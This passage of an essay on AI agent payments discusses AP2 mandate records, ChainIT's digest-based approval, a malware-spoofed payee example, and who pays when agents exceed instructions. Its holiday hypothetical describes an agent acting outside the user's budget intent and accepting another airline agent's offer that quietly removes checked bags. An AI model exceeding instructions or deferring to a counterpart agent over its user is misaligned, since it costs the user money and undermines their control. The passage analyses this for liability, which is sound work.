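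AP2's claim is weakest when the buyer is absent for the purchase and has seen only the limits. The records can show that a $22 bag was within a $25 limit, but the buyer never saw the bag.

It also matters who signs. When the company behind the agent holds the signing key, that company vouches for the buyer's approval. This may be enough in a dispute between the buyer and the shop. But if the buyer is complaining about the agent, the main evidence against the buyer comes from the company they are accusing.

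The parties may also struggle to collect the records. The bank can keep the Payment Mandate, which names the payee and amount, but only the shop or the agent is expected to keep the order itself. AP2 suggests that a future version could let other parties request a copy of the order automatically, using the transaction identifier. For now, it leaves record retention, retrieval and dispute handling to others.

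### Approving a digest, not a screen

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view to confirming readable values. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment systems, and they write that "the approver approves a digest, not a screen". Their approval screen shows the important fields, the risks and the role in which the person is approving, so that people don't approve a bare hash, but the approval attaches to the digest.

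Tying approval to a digest of the transaction helps guard against ordinary business fraud. In one example, a finance director starts a wire transfer of 60,000 dollars, and company policy requires a second approver for transfers above 25,000. If somebody changes the supplier's bank account after the director has approved, the digest changes and the approval no longer counts. Tying approval to what appears on a screen would be weaker, since two managers could approve what they see and the bank could still receive a different file.

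The slogan is right as a rule for what software may execute, and AP2 uses the same binding, as do Kodathala and colleagues. But it is a poor rule for deciding what a person agreed to. If malware shows "Bean & Byte" above a digest for a payment to a stranger, the slogan implies that the buyer approved the payment to the stranger. O'Neill's account implies that they approved a payment to Bean & Byte that never took place. It is sensible to execute only what matches the digest and to judge the person's consent by what the screen showed.

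Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their records don't guarantee how a court will allocate a loss, and that an authorised person can be deceived about the payee or the purpose of an invoice. They also insist that approval can't supply authority the approver never had. If a junior employee without that authority approves the 60,000-dollar transfer, the signature is valid but the transfer is still unauthorised.

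### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Many disputes will not involve a false screen. Wagman imagines an agent booking a family holiday on a 5,000-dollar budget. It buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, books a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the AI company, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment provider, and Wagman finds no rule that determines who bears it. Bramwell (2026) also calls the legal protections "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*.

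At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Some banks have instead put the risk on customers. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to people who gave agents access to their accounts.

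The banks' complaint is reasonable, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer told it to do. A signed mandate would help if it included the instruction. A budget of 5,000 dollars is easy to record, but a request such as "near the beach" may exist only in a chat. Customers' remedies also depend on how they paid. US credit card law lets a cardholder dispute goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, while the debit rules deal mainly with unauthorised transfers and bank errors. Neither helps the customer much when the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

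Wagman suggests settling the question in advance, for example by placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card networks did something similar when they made the party that hadn't adopted chip cards pay for certain counterfeit fraud. Wagman thinks the companies now writing the payment protocols are unlikely to agree on such a rule themselves, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

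The test gives no clear answer for the holiday, since the user could have given better instructions and the AI company could have built a more careful agent. It is much easier to apply to the buyer who approved 9f3c61d0…. The company that designed the approval screen could easily have shown the payee's name, and the buyer had no way to find it out. That company should bear the loss unless the buyer had turned off a readable display.
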